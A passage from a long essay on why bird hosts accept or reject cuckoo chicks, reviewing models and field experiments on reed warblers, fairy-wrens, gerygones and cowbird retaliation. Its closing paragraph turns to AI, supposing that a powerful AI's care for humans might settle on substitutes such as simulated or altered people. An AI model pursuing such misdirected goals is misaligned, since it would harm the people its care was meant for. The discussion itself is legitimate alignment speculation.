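Chick rejection would spread in a population with no defence, but an egg rejecter that also began to reject chicks would raise fewer young than one that rejected only eggs. Britton (2009), in *Evolution in a host-parasite system*, calls this strategy-blocking, where one defence stops another from spreading even though the second would have been beneficial on its own. He gives acacia trees as a possible parallel. Some house ants that drive off plant-eating animals and others make cyanide compounds, but none does both. In the 2002 model, hosts with both defences were even less likely than pure chick rejecters to establish themselves among egg rejecters. The table shows the reverse order for those two, so the order depends on the values chosen.

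The table holds parasitism at 10%, which leaves open whether cuckoos could become common enough for a second defence to pay. Britton's model lets their numbers change. In slightly rewritten notation, the number of breeding birds that each host contributes to the next year, before crowding, is

*w* = *s* + *R*[*ek* + (1 − *e*)*dm*]

Here *s* is the chance that an adult survives the year, *R* is the number of young that an unparasitised host without defences adds to the breeding population, and *e* is the share of nests that escape parasitism. In unparasitised nests, a defending host keeps a fraction *k* of its normal output after losses from its own mistakes. In parasitised nests, its defence works with probability *d* and, when it works, recovers a fraction *m* of normal output.

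A richer environment supports more hosts, which support more cuckoos. As cuckoos increase, *e* falls until egg rejecters do as well as undefended hosts. Over a range of still richer environments, egg rejecters gradually replace undefended hosts while cuckoo numbers stay level. Cuckoos then increase again until *w* falls to 1, where the hosts barely replace themselves and cannot support more cuckoos. With values chosen for reed warblers, cuckoos reach this ceiling before chick rejection becomes worthwhile, however rich the environment.

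With values for the superb fairy-wren, an Australian host, the model gives the opposite result, and chick rejection blocks egg rejection. Fairy-wrens that desert a cuckoo chick are much more likely than reed warblers to raise another brood in the same season, so they recover more by rejecting late. Britton found no fundamental reason a host could not reject both eggs and chicks, and expected to see both defences where hosts have a high breeding rate relative to their death rate and the environment is rich.

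### Does this explain the reed warbler?

Rare encounters best explain acceptance in hosts that remove most of the cuckoo eggs laid in their nests. Reed warblers reject only about a fifth of cuckoo eggs, so at 6% parasitism about 4.9% of their nests would still have a cuckoo chick. If rejecting that chick gains one young and a mistake loses three, egg rejection lowers the highest tolerable error rate only from 2.1% to 1.7%, so it currently does little to weaken selection for a defence against chicks.

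Grim's own prediction makes this harder to explain. He expected chick rejection to evolve mainly in hosts that have to accept parasitic eggs because the eggs look so much like their own, and today's reed warbler seems to be such a host. One reply is that reed warblers do desert about 15% of cuckoo chicks. Another is that cuckoo eggs probably matched less well in the past, so the warblers would have removed more of them and met fewer chicks. But if better mimicry has since made chick rejection worthwhile, its rarity today is due to evolutionary lag.

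The dunnock is a clearer exception to Grim's prediction. It rejects no cuckoo eggs, so it meets every chick that hatches from them, and egg rejection cannot be what prevents it from evolving chick rejection. The Australian gerygones fit the prediction better, because they accept cuckoo eggs but remove the chicks.

Rare encounters produce an equilibrium only if the host's mistakes exceed the limit. Accepting chicks then lasts as long as egg rejection keeps the chicks rare. If the host makes no mistakes, selection still favors rejecting chicks, and rarity only slows the spread of rejection. In the earlier example of a cuckoo host with 6% parasitism, a gene for chick rejection took 870 generations to spread. If the host already rejected 80% of cuckoo eggs, it would take about 4,500 generations. Acceptance during that time would be evolutionary lag, and the gene would also be more likely to disappear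 by chance before it spread.

Strategy-blocking should therefore not stop hosts from evolving a rule that never harms their own young. Deserting any brood that stays in the nest too long is close to such a rule. Strategy-blocking better explains why a host might lack an error-prone way of recognising chicks than why hosts so rarely reject cuckoo chicks by any method.

### Parasites that destroy the nests of rejecters

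In the explanations so far, the parasite does not respond when a host rejects its egg. In 1979 the biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested that it might return and destroy the nests of hosts that did so, much as a mafia enforces payment. Hosts would then accept the parasite to avoid losing their whole nest.

Recognition errors raise *c*, the loss that rejecters suffer in unparasitised nests, while retaliation lowers *b*, their gain in parasitised nests. If retaliation makes *b* negative, rejecting harms the host at any parasitism rate, even if the host never mistakes its own egg for a foreign one. Acceptance is then an equilibrium enforced by the parasite.

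Retaliation can favour acceptance only if an accepting host raises some of its own young. Davies points out that hosts of an evicting cuckoo raise none, so they have nothing to lose by rejecting and might escape parasitism at their next attempt. Retaliation could help explain why hosts accept cowbirds or great spotted cuckoos, but not why reed warblers accept common cuckoos.

The parasite must also gain something by returning to destroy the nest. If the host can breed again that season, the parasite gets another nest to lay in. Zahavi's critics objected that destroying the nest takes effort and cannot bring back the lost egg. To use the replacement nest, she has to check her eggs after laying them and find the new nest in time.

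A retaliating cuckoo gains more if the host also learns to accept. In the model in *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites*, retaliation can spread when hosts adjust their behaviour after losing a nest, because this benefits the parasite's later young. This raises the question of how either habit could begin, since parasites benefit from retaliating only if hosts are flexible, and hosts benefit from being flexible only if many parasites already retaliate. According to *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance*, several models produce cycles in which retaliation evolves when rejection is common. Acceptance would then rise and fall instead of settling at a fixed level.

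### The magpie and warbler experiments

Manuel Soler and colleagues published the first experimental evidence of retaliation in 1995, from magpies parasitised by great spotted cuckoos in southern Spain. They removed the cuckoo eggs from some parasitised nests and left them in others, and the nests without cuckoo eggs suffered more predation. Northern Woodlands' *Raise my chicks or else* reports that the cuckoos usually returned to these nests and damaged or destroyed them.

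It is less clear that magpies gain by accepting cuckoo eggs to avoid retaliation. *An experimental test of host's life history traits modulation*, a study of magpies at La Calahorra in southern Spain, reports that magpie young rarely fledge from parasitised nests there. If cuckoos destroyed 60% of rejecters' nests and the other 40% produced three young each, rejecters would average 1.2 young even without nesting again. For retaliation to favour acceptance, accepters would have to raise more than that alongside a cuckoo. The La Calahorra magpies reject only about 5% of real cuckoo eggs, although cuckoos have parasitised 16% to 66% of nests, depending on the year. Retaliation alone may not explain so much acceptance.

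*Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance* (Hoover and Robinson 2007) describes a more closely controlled experiment with brown-headed cowbirds. The host, the prothonotary warbler, nests in holes in the flooded forests of southern Illinois and accepts cowbird eggs. The warblers used nest boxes on greased poles, which kept out most predators, and nearly all nests succeeded when the researchers left cowbird eggs alone. In 2002 they removed cowbird eggs from 50 nests for another study, and only 60% of those nests succeeded.

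From 2003 to 2006 they tested whether cowbirds were responsible by removing some cowbird eggs, leaving others in place, and using smaller entrance holes to keep cowbirds out of some boxes.

| Cowbird egg | Cowbirds' access to the box | Nests | Nests destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removed | Open throughout | 46 | 56% |
| Never laid | Open throughout | 72 | 20% |
| Left in place | Open throughout | 32 | 6% |
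| Removed | Closed once incubation began | 16 | 0% |
| Never laid | Closed throughout | 16 | 0% |

The closed boxes are the best evidence against other explanations. If the warblers had abandoned their nests because a person took an egg, they should have done so whether or not a cowbird could get in. Cowbirds also destroyed none of 17 unparasitised nests that warblers started after the cowbirds had finished laying for the year.

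Twenty of the females that lost a nest were found breeding again, and cowbirds parasitised 85% of their new nests, compared with 36% of 81 other nests at the same time. This supports the idea that cowbirds gain by forcing a host to start again.

Open nests from which Hoover and Robinson had removed the cowbird egg produced 60% fewer warblers than open nests that kept it. The researchers followed only one nest per pair, so this may overstate the loss over a season. If every pair that lost its nest bred again and did as well as an average accepter, rejecters would still produce about 9% fewer warblers than accepters. A pair whose second nest escaped parasitism could do as well by rejecting.

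### What critics of the mafia hypothesis dispute

Cowbirds also destroyed a fifth of the open nests that had never contained a cowbird egg, which cannot be retaliation. Biologists call this farming. The parasite destroys a nest she cannot use so that the host builds another in which she can lay. A nest from which someone has removed her egg may look to a cowbird much like one that no cowbird has used.

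Hoover and Robinson argue that farming alone should have destroyed both kinds of nest equally often, whereas cowbirds destroyed 56% of the nests that had lost a cowbird egg and 20% of those that never held one. However, a female knows where she has laid and may visit that nest more often. She could then destroy it more often simply because it holds no cowbird egg, without responding to the loss of her own. Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022), in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, consider it possible that cowbirds farm but do not retaliate, and call for more experiments to separate the two. The host loses its nest either way, but retaliation requires the female that laid the egg to return, whereas any female could farm the nest.

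Farming can occur even when a host cannot raise its own young beside the parasite. *Farming Behavior by the Large Hawk‐Cuckoo* describes cases in which the large hawk-cuckoo, an Asian relative of the common cuckoo, removed nestlings without eating them. One nestling, a scimitar babbler, crawled back into its ground nest and later fledged.

Turner and colleagues looked for retaliation in records of dark-eyed juncos, small ground-nesting songbirds, at a field station in Virginia. Between 1990 and 2012, researchers there removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests and left them in 46. Nests from which they removed the eggs were more likely to fledge young than nests where they left them, and did about as well as 1,539 unparasitised nests. If cowbirds had destroyed half of the nests from which eggs were removed, as they did in Illinois, those nests should have done worse than the ones that kept the cowbird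 eggs.

The junco records come from ordinary fieldwork, so the researchers did not assign nests to the two groups at random or remove junco eggs from any group as a control. Rodents and other predators could also reach the nests, which makes a small effect of cowbirds harder to detect. This population was also unlikely to show the mafia effect. Only five of the 46 nests that kept a cowbird egg fledged a junco, so the hosts gained very little by accepting. Cowbirds had arrived only in the 1960s, and juncos accept their eggs, so the cowbirds had met almost no rejection before researchers began removing eggs. Turner and colleagues suggest that cowbirds may retaliate only in some places, or that only some females may do so.

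If retaliation is rare, that would explain how catbirds and robins can reject nearly every cowbird egg. If cowbirds everywhere destroyed rejecters' nests, those hosts should have raised more young by accepting the eggs. Perhaps they began rejecting eggs before any cowbird retaliated, or perhaps cowbirds can revisit a warbler's nest box more easily than a hidden nest in a bush. Hoover and Robinson thought that fixed, conspicuous nest sites might make the warblers they studied unusually vulnerable.

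Evidence that parasites retaliate for lost chicks is weaker still. The Illinois warblers lost nests only at the egg stage. *Great spotted cuckoo nestlings have no antipredatory effect* (Soler et al., 2017) describes a study of magpie broods between 2007 and 2009 in which researchers replaced cuckoo hatchlings with magpie hatchlings. They saw no sign that cuckoos attacked these nests afterwards, but they did not find this surprising, and the experiment had a different purpose. Retaliation may help keep some hosts accepting eggs, but nobody has shown that it keeps them accepting chicks.

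### Hosts that lose little by accepting

A host may also accept a cuckoo chick because parasitism does it little lasting harm. In papers from 1996 and 1998 that Davies discusses, Lesley and Michael Brooker argued this about the splendid fairy-wren of Western Australia, a host of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo. The cuckoo chick destroys the whole brood, but the breeding season can last five months, so a pair that has raised a cuckoo still has time to nest again.

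The wrens can more easily make up for a lost brood because their young stay on the parents' territory until at least the following year, and the territory has room for only so many. A pair that has already raised a brood is therefore less likely to breed again that season, whereas a parasitised pair still has room for another brood and can end the year with as many young as its neighbours.

Davies accepted that a long season makes cuckoos less harmful, but asked why the wrens do not reject the egg and save themselves the work of raising the chick. Low losses make *b* small but not negative. If rejection had no drawbacks, selection should eventually favour it even if it saved only a little work.

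A long season also reduces the harm from mistakes, because a pair that throws out its own brood can nest again. Suppose that losing a brood, to a cuckoo or by mistake, reduces a pair's output over the season by only 0.3 young instead of three. If rejecting would avoid all of that loss in a parasitised nest, both *b* and the harm from each mistake shrink tenfold. Rejecting still becomes beneficial at the same parasitism rate, but selection in either direction is much weaker, so chance matters more and any defence spreads slowly.

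In Britton's model, the long Australian breeding season explains why superb fairy-wrens reject cuckoo chicks. A long season favours rejection if a bird must desert early to have time for another brood, but acceptance if it can raise that brood even after the cuckoo has left. Acceptance where seasons are long could therefore reflect lag, if rejection spreads too slowly, or equilibrium, if the small harm from rejecting outweighs the small benefit.

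Other hosts seem to do better by accepting a parasitic egg than by rejecting it. Krüger (2011), in *Brood parasitism selects for no defence in a cuckoo host*, studied the Cape bulbul, a South African songbird parasitised by the Jacobin cuckoo. The cuckoo's plain white egg looks nothing like the bulbul's spotted ones, so a bulbul could hardly confuse them. But the egg is too large for the bulbul to eject, and its only other option is to desert the nest. A deserting pair has to nest again later in the season, when the risks of predation and parasitism are higher. Krüger concluded that the bulbuls do best by accepting the egg.

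Desertion can be the worse choice only because some parasitised nests still produce bulbuls. Many Jacobin cuckoos lay at the wrong time, and their eggs do not hatch early enough to harm the brood. This equilibrium does not depend on recognition errors, and it would be hard to infer from the appearance of the eggs, which suggests an obvious case of lag. Davies describes a similar choice for small-billed cowbird hosts that cannot remove the parasite's thick-shelled egg. They may do better to accept it than to desert if nest sites are scarce or food declines through the season, and if they can raise some of their own young beside the cowbird.

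Acceptance would harm the host even less overall if the parasite protected the nest. Great spotted cuckoo chicks secrete a foul-smelling substance that repels some predators, but biologists disagree about whether this helps the host's young. Soler and colleagues found no such benefit in carrion crow or magpie nests in southern Spain. *Formal comment to Soler et al* replies that predators took only 7 of the 66 crow nests surveyed, too few to reveal a protective effect. Carrion crows were the main predator of the magpie nests, and the secretion hardly deters them. In another part of southern Spain, where carrion crows are rare, magpie nests with cuckoo chicks were more successful. If the benefit is real, it varies with the local predators, so acceptance might be the host's best response only in some areas.

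Hosts may also evolve tolerance, meaning that they still raise the parasite but breed in ways that reduce the harm. The Brookers suggested that cuckoos had selected for small clutches in superb fairy-wrens, since a pair with fewer eggs loses fewer when a cuckoo destroys the clutch.

Smaller clutches also produce fewer young in every nest that escapes parasitism. If a pair raises *n* young from an unparasitised nest and none from a parasitised one, its average is (1 − *p*)*n*, where *p* is the parasitism rate. Whatever the rate, the average is highest when *n* is highest. A smaller clutch could help only if the effort it saved let the parents survive better or nest more often. Medina and colleagues (2017) built a model that predicted parasitism should leave clutch size unchanged or increase it. They also compared many species and found that hosts did not lay smaller clutches than other birds,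 and that hosts that lost more to their parasites laid larger ones. Small clutches therefore do not seem to be a general form of tolerance, though the result leaves open whether repeat nesting serves that purpose in hosts such as the splendid fairy-wren.

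## Hosts that do reject chicks, and what they show

Each explanation of why hosts accept cuckoo chicks also predicts which hosts, if any, should reject them. Until 2003 biologists could hardly test these predictions, because they knew of almost no host that defended itself against the chick of an evicting cuckoo. Since then they have found chick rejection in superb fairy-wrens, several species of gerygone and the reed warbler.

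### Fairy-wrens that desert cuckoo chicks

Superb fairy-wrens build domed nests in south-eastern Australia. Their main parasite is Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, and the shining bronze-cuckoo uses them occasionally. *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* (Langmore, Hunt and Kilner, 2003) reported that the wrens never rejected cuckoo eggs but deserted 40% of nests with a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick and all nests with a lone shining bronze-cuckoo chick.

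The fairy-wrens appear to respond both to finding a single chick in the nest and to the way it begs. A cuckoo chick is alone once it has evicted the brood, but so is a fairy-wren chick whose siblings have died, so a pair that deserted every lone chick would lose some of its own. The loss would be small, because such a nest can produce only one fledgling and deserting leaves time for another brood. If the pair had an even chance of raising three young from a new nest, it could expect 1.5 young on average, compared with at most one from the old nest. Deserting lone chicks would then increase the number of young a pair raised even without cuckoos, so the habit need not have evolved as a defence against them.

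Desertion also depends on the female's history and on whether cuckoos are in the area. *Learned recognition of brood parasitic cuckoos in the superb fairy-wren Malurus cyaneus* (Langmore, Feeney and colleagues, 2012) cites a 2009 study in which females that had never raised a brood of their own rejected fewer cuckoo chicks than experienced females did, and made more mistakes.

Inexperienced females may do worse because they don't yet know their own chicks, as Lotem's model assumes, or because they don't recognise adult cuckoos and so don't notice that the risk is high. To test whether wrens learn to recognise cuckoos, the researchers showed them a freeze-dried shining bronze-cuckoo and a harmless honeyeater at four sites around Canberra, all within 3.5 km of one another, so the birds probably interbred. Where cuckoos were common, the wrens mobbed the cuckoo intensively. Where cuckoos were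 rare, most wrens treated it much like the honeyeater, but those that had met cuckoos before still mobbed it. Wrens therefore seem to learn to recognise adult cuckoos, and inexperienced females may make some or all of their mistakes with chicks because they haven't yet learned to do so.

Fairy-wren chicks may also learn a call that identifies them to their parents. Diane Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues reported in 2012 that the female calls to her eggs during incubation, and that her chicks later beg with a note from that call. A cuckoo hatches sooner and has less time to learn it. If the parents compare begging with the mother's own call, rather than with the chicks in their first nest, they cannot misimprint on a cuckoo. However, according to *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system*, nestlings may not beg with properly structured calls until they are three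 or four days old, and by then a cuckoo has usually destroyed the brood.

### Gerygones that carry chicks out of the nest

Gerygones are small songbirds of Australia and the south-west Pacific, and some of them remove the cuckoo chick early enough to save their own young. *The co-evolution of bronze-cuckoos (Chalcites spp.) and their hosts* (Sato 2013) describes the first recordings of this, which Sato and colleagues published in 2010. They filmed large-billed gerygones in the mangroves of Darwin, where little bronze-cuckoos parasitised 36% to 41% of nests. The films cover 523 hours at 22 nests, half of them parasitised.

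At five nests an adult dragged a live, struggling chick outside and dropped it. The birds ejected only a cuckoo chick at two nests and only a chick of their own at two others. At the fifth they ejected both, along with one of their own eggs. They therefore ejected their own young at as many nests as they ejected cuckoos. A cuckoo later fledged from one of the nests where the hosts had removed their own chick, and Sato acknowledged that the films did not show that the hosts had saved any of their brood. Coloured rings identified two of the birds as the nest's owners, so intruders cannot explain every case.

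Ejecting chicks need not be harmful where cuckoos are this common, even if hosts often make mistakes. Suppose cuckoos parasitise 36% of nests, and a pair finds half of the cuckoo chicks and saves one of its own young each time. Ejection then breaks even if the pair throws out one of its own chicks in 28% of unparasitised nests. The films show such a mistake at one of 11 unparasitised nests, but this sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 40%.

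Tokue and Ueda reported a clearer result from the mangrove gerygone, also in 2010. As Grim describes it, these hosts ejected the cuckoo almost as soon as it hatched and made no mistakes, though the sample was small. He noted that birds also remove sick and dead chicks from their nests, so researchers needed to show that the ejected cuckoos had been healthy.

The largest sample comes from New Caledonia, where the fan-tailed gerygone is the only host of the local shining bronze-cuckoo. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* reports 190 active nests found over six breeding seasons, 30 of them parasitised. Fifteen cuckoo chicks hatched, including four that the researchers had raised from the egg in an incubator and placed in nests. The parents ejected all 15 within 24 hours. The researchers saw no parent eject its own chick in the 87 broods whose colour they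 could record, which suggests a true error rate below about 4%. At 16% parasitism, if each correct ejection saves one chick and each mistake loses one, ejection would save at least as many chicks as it lost if parents made mistakes in up to 19% of unparasitised nests.

It is unclear how fan-tailed gerygones recognise a cuckoo chick. Their own chicks have either pinkish-grey or dark brown skin, and some broods contain both. Researchers used photographs of 22 chicks to model how the colours would look to a bird. The two kinds of gerygone chick differed from each other in skin colour more than the cuckoo differed from either. Parents that relied on skin colour should therefore throw out their own young in mixed broods, but none of the eight pairs with such broods did. The parents also cannot simply remove the odd one out, because they lay about two eggs and the cuckoo usually takes one, so the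 nest typically holds one chick of each species. The researchers suggested that the parents combine several visual features, perhaps with sound or smell, because domed nests are dark inside.

Large-billed gerygones in Cairns, in north-eastern Australia, usually remove cuckoo chicks within a few hours of hatching, according to Birds in Backyards' *Study reveals how a mother always knows her chicks*. Noh, Gloag and Langmore found in *True recognition of nestlings by hosts selects for mimetic cuckoo chicks* (2018) that these birds compare a hatchling with an internal template, using features that include the number of its down feathers. Seeing an adult cuckoo at the nest during laying also affected their response.

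Noh and colleagues concluded that the template must be largely inborn. They reasoned partly from Lotem's argument that learning it from the first brood would be too risky, so their conclusion is not independent evidence for that argument. Sato argued instead that gerygones could learn without too much risk, because cuckoo and host chicks sometimes share the nest for a while. A first-time parent would then see its own young as well as the cuckoo. In New Caledonia, cuckoo and gerygone chicks were found together in six broods. To settle the question, researchers would have to control what first-time breeders see in their nests and test the same birds in later years.

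### Why gerygones keep the egg

Noh reports in *An imposter in the nest* that large-billed gerygones accept cuckoo eggs that look nothing like their own. This is surprising because they can recognise a cuckoo chick on its first day. Sato suggests that keeping the egg protects the host's clutch when more than one cuckoo visits the nest.

Suppose a gerygone lays three eggs, and each visiting cuckoo removes one egg at random before laying its own. After the first visit, the nest holds two gerygone eggs and one cuckoo egg. If the host keeps all three, the next cuckoo has a two-in-three chance of taking a gerygone egg, which leaves the host with 1.33 of its own on average. If the host has thrown out the cuckoo egg, the next cuckoo takes one of the two gerygone eggs, which leaves the host with one. A host that can eject cuckoo chicks later therefore does better to keep the cuckoo egg.

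This benefit depends on small clutches and repeated parasitism. It also depends on removing the cuckoo chicks before they evict anything, so it cannot explain why fairy-wrens accept cuckoo eggs. The poor light in a domed nest may matter for both hosts. Grim points out that dark bronze-cuckoo eggs are hard to see there, which could force a host to accept them, just as a close match to its own eggs would.

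### A time limit in place of recognition

Reed warblers will feed any chick that an experimenter puts in their nest. But at fish ponds in the south-eastern Czech Republic, they deserted 9 of 57 cuckoo chicks, when the chicks were on average 14.6 days old. Grim (2006), in *Experimental evidence for chick discrimination without recognition*, investigated why. Feeding a cuckoo might exhaust the parents, they might abandon any chick that is alone, or they might stop caring for any brood after a fixed time.

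Grim tested these possibilities using only warbler chicks. He set up broods of one and of four, then swapped broods of different ages between nests. Parents that received younger chicks had to feed them for four or five days longer than usual, while parents that received older chicks finished early. Because one chick needs much less food than four, he could lengthen the period of care without increasing the work.

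| Period of care | Nests | Nests deserted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer than usual, four chicks | 13 | 3 |
| Longer than usual, one chick | 14 | 3 |
| Usual length | 48 | 0 |
| Shorter than usual | 30 | 0 |

The results fit a time limit on parental care. When care ran long, parents with one chick deserted as often as parents with four, so exhaustion was not the cause. Parents never deserted a lone chick that left the nest on time. Alarm at chicks that suddenly looked younger does not seem to explain the desertions either, because parents deserted three to six days after the swap, and those whose chicks suddenly looked older never did.

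A host can follow such a rule without knowing what its chicks look like, because it needs only some internal process that changes with time. Grim suggested a hormone and cited experiments on the pied flycatcher. In this species, prolactin, which is involved in parental care, stays high for 16 or 17 days after incubation begins. It fell sharply even in females whose eggs the researchers had kept from hatching on time.

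The rule works because cuckoos develop slowly. All the ordinary warbler broods that Grim timed left the nest within 13 days. A cuckoo probably cannot leave before 16 or 17 days, because its feet are too weak to grip the reeds. With a limit between those ages, warblers would lose only chicks that grew unusually slowly, for example when food was short. The warblers made no mistakes at 78 nests, but their true error rate could still be as high as about 4%. The limit could also do more harm in a cold, wet summer than it did in the years of the experiment.

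Cuckoos would find this defence hard to overcome. Looking or sounding more like a warbler would not help, and Grim argues that the chick already grows as fast as its hosts can feed it. Parents that desert at two weeks have provided about a third of the care the chick needs to become independent, but they avoid feeding it for another week in the nest and two or three weeks outside it.

Most warblers did not desert. They raised 21 of the 27 broods that needed longer care, and some of those chicks left the nest younger than usual, as though their parents had pushed them to go. Grim thought that individual warblers differ in how long they will continue caring for a chick, so a cuckoo's survival may depend on which pair raises it.

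### Cuckoo chicks that resemble the host's own

If hosts reject chicks that look unlike their own, cuckoo chicks that resemble the host's should survive more often. *Visual mimicry of host nestlings by cuckoos* (2011) reports that the chicks of three bronze-cuckoo species closely resemble their own hosts' young, as the hosts would see them. The little bronze-cuckoo chick has blackish skin and white down, like the chicks of its host, the large-billed gerygone. The common cuckoo's chick, in contrast, looks little like a young warbler.

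Parasitic chicks that grow up beside the host's young might compete better for food if they resemble them. A bronze-cuckoo chick has no competitors after it evicts its nestmates, so Sato argues that its resemblance to host chicks must have another cause, and that hosts probably produced it by rejecting odd-looking chicks. Desertion rates in fairy-wrens are consistent with this, since the wrens deserted fewer than half of their regular parasite's chicks but all of their occasional parasite's chicks.

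Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks can also adjust their begging calls. When newly hatched, they sound much like fairy-wren chicks. When researchers moved some to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills, another small Australian songbird, the chicks gradually changed the length and pitch range of their calls until they sounded like young thornbills. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* treats this as a clear case of calls that change during development. A cuckoo that can match the calls of several hosts' chicks is harder for hosts to detect by sound than one with a fixed call.

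The 2026 field study *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* found that young cuckoos raised by brown babblers sounded like their hosts' young, whereas those raised by blackcap babblers did not. Nobody has recorded either host rejecting a cuckoo chick, so the researchers considered explanations other than chick rejection, including a general-purpose call that works on several babbler species.

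Mimicry may also help to split one cuckoo species into several. A chick that closely matches one host's young may look wrong to another host, so selection would favour different chick appearances in cuckoo lines that use different hosts. Mongabay's *Masters of deception cuckoos evolving into new species* (2024) reports research finding that cuckoos whose chicks evict the host's brood form new species faster than both non-parasitic cuckoos and those whose chicks grow up beside the host's young. This would be expected if hosts that lose their whole brood impose the strongest selection. But the research compares groups of species, which may differ in other ways that affect how quickly they split.

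### Why accepting a good mimic is not evidence of having no defence

A fairy-wren that raises a Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo may still be able to reject a chick. The cuckoo may fall within the wren's acceptance threshold, as a well-matched egg does for a reed warbler. Biologists who studied only the wrens that accepted these cuckoos might have concluded that the species had no defence. Grim argues that researchers can establish whether a host has a defence only by changing a chick's appearance or voice, or by giving the host chicks of different species.

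A rejection rate therefore depends on the parasite as well as the host. A low rate can mean that the host never evolved a defence, or that it has one which the cuckoo has since overcome. On the lag account, the first kind of host has not evolved a defence yet. The second kind already has one, and a stricter threshold for rejecting chicks might only lead it to reject more of its own young.

This does not explain why reed warblers accept common cuckoos. Researchers have given them blackbird and thrush chicks, which look no more like young warblers than a cuckoo does, and the warblers fed those too. The warblers' time limit is a defence, but such an experiment would have to run for two weeks to detect it.

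### What each account predicted

The chick-rejecting hosts differ in how often cuckoos use their nests and in how they treat cuckoo eggs. The figures below come from different places and were collected using different methods, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Host | Parasitism rate | Response to eggs | Cuckoo chicks rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superb fairy-wren | 0% to 45%, depending on the year, at one site | Rejects about 11% of odd-looking model eggs | 40% of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos and all shining bronze-cuckoos |
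| Large-billed gerygone, Darwin | 36% to 41% | Accepts cuckoo eggs | At 3 of 11 parasitised nests filmed |
| Fan-tailed gerygone | 16% | Accepts cuckoo eggs | 15 of 15 |
| Reed warbler | 6% on average in Britain | Rejects about a fifth of cuckoo eggs in Britain | 9 of 57 in the Czech Republic |

The lag hypothesis holds that acceptance lasts because defences spread slowly. If so, hosts should evolve chick rejection soonest where they gain most from it, and the gerygones fit this prediction. If birds made no mistakes and each ejection saved half a brood, a gene for ejecting cuckoo chicks would take about 56 generations to spread from one bird in 10,000 to 99 in 100 at 36% parasitism. It would take about 150 generations at New Caledonia's 16%, compared with 870 in the earlier example of a cuckoo host at 6%.

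Lag explains the order in which defences appear less well. Removing an egg usually saves at least as many young as removing a chick, so egg rejection should generally evolve first. Yet fairy-wrens and gerygones have evolved chick rejection without egg rejection. Supporters of lag can answer that the right mutation for egg rejection never arose, but that could explain any order. Dark nests, small bills and the benefit of diluting the clutch are more specific explanations, and they imply that rejecting eggs would have brought these hosts no net benefit.

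The reed warbler's time limit may be the best case for lag. Most equilibrium explanations depend on rejection causing mistakes or on hosts having a better defence at an earlier stage, but this rule seems to cause few mistakes, and warblers accept most cuckoo eggs. The rule should therefore be spreading wherever cuckoos are regularly present, but slowly, because the gain is small. If deserting at two weeks were worth a tenth of a normal brood and cuckoos used 6% of nests, the habit would need about 2,200 generations to spread from one bird in 10,000 to 99 in 100. Grim thinks cuckoos have used his study population for only a short time, which would put the warblers at an early stage of this spread. Lag is a plausible explanation here, but there is no evidence that desertion is inherited or becoming more common.

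Lotem's misimprinting model predicted that hosts would learn to reject chicks mainly where the parasite shares the nest with the host's young. Bronze-cuckoos and common cuckoos both evict the host's eggs or young, so the model predicted that their hosts would accept the chicks. Some of these hosts reject them, so the model failed to predict which species would reject chicks.

Lotem's model has held up better as a claim about learning. The warblers' time limit involves no learned image of a chick. The gerygones may have an inborn template, and fairy-wrens may use the number of chicks in the nest or the mother's own call. All of these avoid the mistake the model describes. The hardest case for the model is the female fairy-wren that discriminates better after raising her own brood. If she is learning how her young look or sound, some wrens should learn from a cuckoo and later desert their own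 chicks. But few studies have followed known females from their first nest, and the improvement may come from learning about adult cuckoos.

The model cannot explain why a gerygone might have an inborn template when a reed warbler seems to have none. The reason may be the rate of parasitism, which is 36% for the gerygone and 6% for the warbler. At the higher rate, a host can make far more mistakes and still benefit from rejecting chicks. A crude template could therefore evolve in gerygones and improve over time, but it would harm warblers from the start.

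Grim predicted that chick rejection would evolve mainly in hosts that let most cuckoo eggs hatch. This is the most successful of the predictions, because fairy-wrens and gerygones, which both reject chicks, accept nearly all cuckoo eggs. Grim already had the fairy-wren evidence, published in 2003, when he made the prediction, but the gerygone studies came later and provided a real test.

Many hosts, such as the dunnock, accept parasitic chicks even though they meet the predicted condition under which chick rejection can evolve. The grey gerygone of New Zealand, a close relative of the chick-rejecting species, also accepts them, according to a personal communication cited in *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system*. Parasitism may be too infrequent in these hosts for selection to favour a defence, or the defence may not have arisen yet. Comparing parasitism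 rates across gerygone species would help to distinguish these possibilities.

*Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour* lists experiments in which three thornbill species used by Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo rejected between 0% and 12.5% of odd-looking model eggs. If rare encounters are the main obstacle to chick rejection, some of these thornbills should reject a chick that neither looks nor sounds like their own.

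### How few hosts anyone has tested

These comparisons rest on a handful of species, several of them closely related. The gerygones may have inherited chick rejection from a common ancestor, in which case they are closer to one example than to three. Bronze-cuckoo hosts also share domed nests and small clutches, and some have long breeding seasons, so it is hard to tell which of these traits matters for chick rejection.

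More hosts probably reject chicks than researchers have recorded. Grim lists ways in which studies can miss rejection. Parents may bring a parasite less food or poorer food, so that it grows slowly but does not die in the nest. They may also reject it only shortly before it fledges or after it has left, and many field studies stop before then. A host may also respond only to a combination of cues, so an experiment that changes the chick's voice or colour alone would miss the effect.

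Grim wrote that by 2011 every recent study looking for discrimination against parasitic chicks had found some. This suggests that the behaviour is less rare than textbooks implied, though researchers may have chosen hosts that already showed signs of it, and studies that find nothing are harder to publish. Biologists still need to choose ordinary hosts without knowing how they respond to foreign chicks, test them with such chicks, and watch until the young are independent.

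## Would an AI's care for humans settle on substitutes?

A reed warbler feeding a cuckoo chick is giving parental care to a bird that is not its young. Some writers on artificial intelligence think an AI's care for humans could be misdirected in a similar way. If a very powerful AI, trained largely on human writing, came to care about humans to some degree, something other than the people now alive might satisfy that care better than they do. A substitute here is anything that satisfies an agent's care for humans without being one of the humans the care was meant for. It could be a simulated person, a population bred to be easy to please, or an existing person whom the AI had altered.

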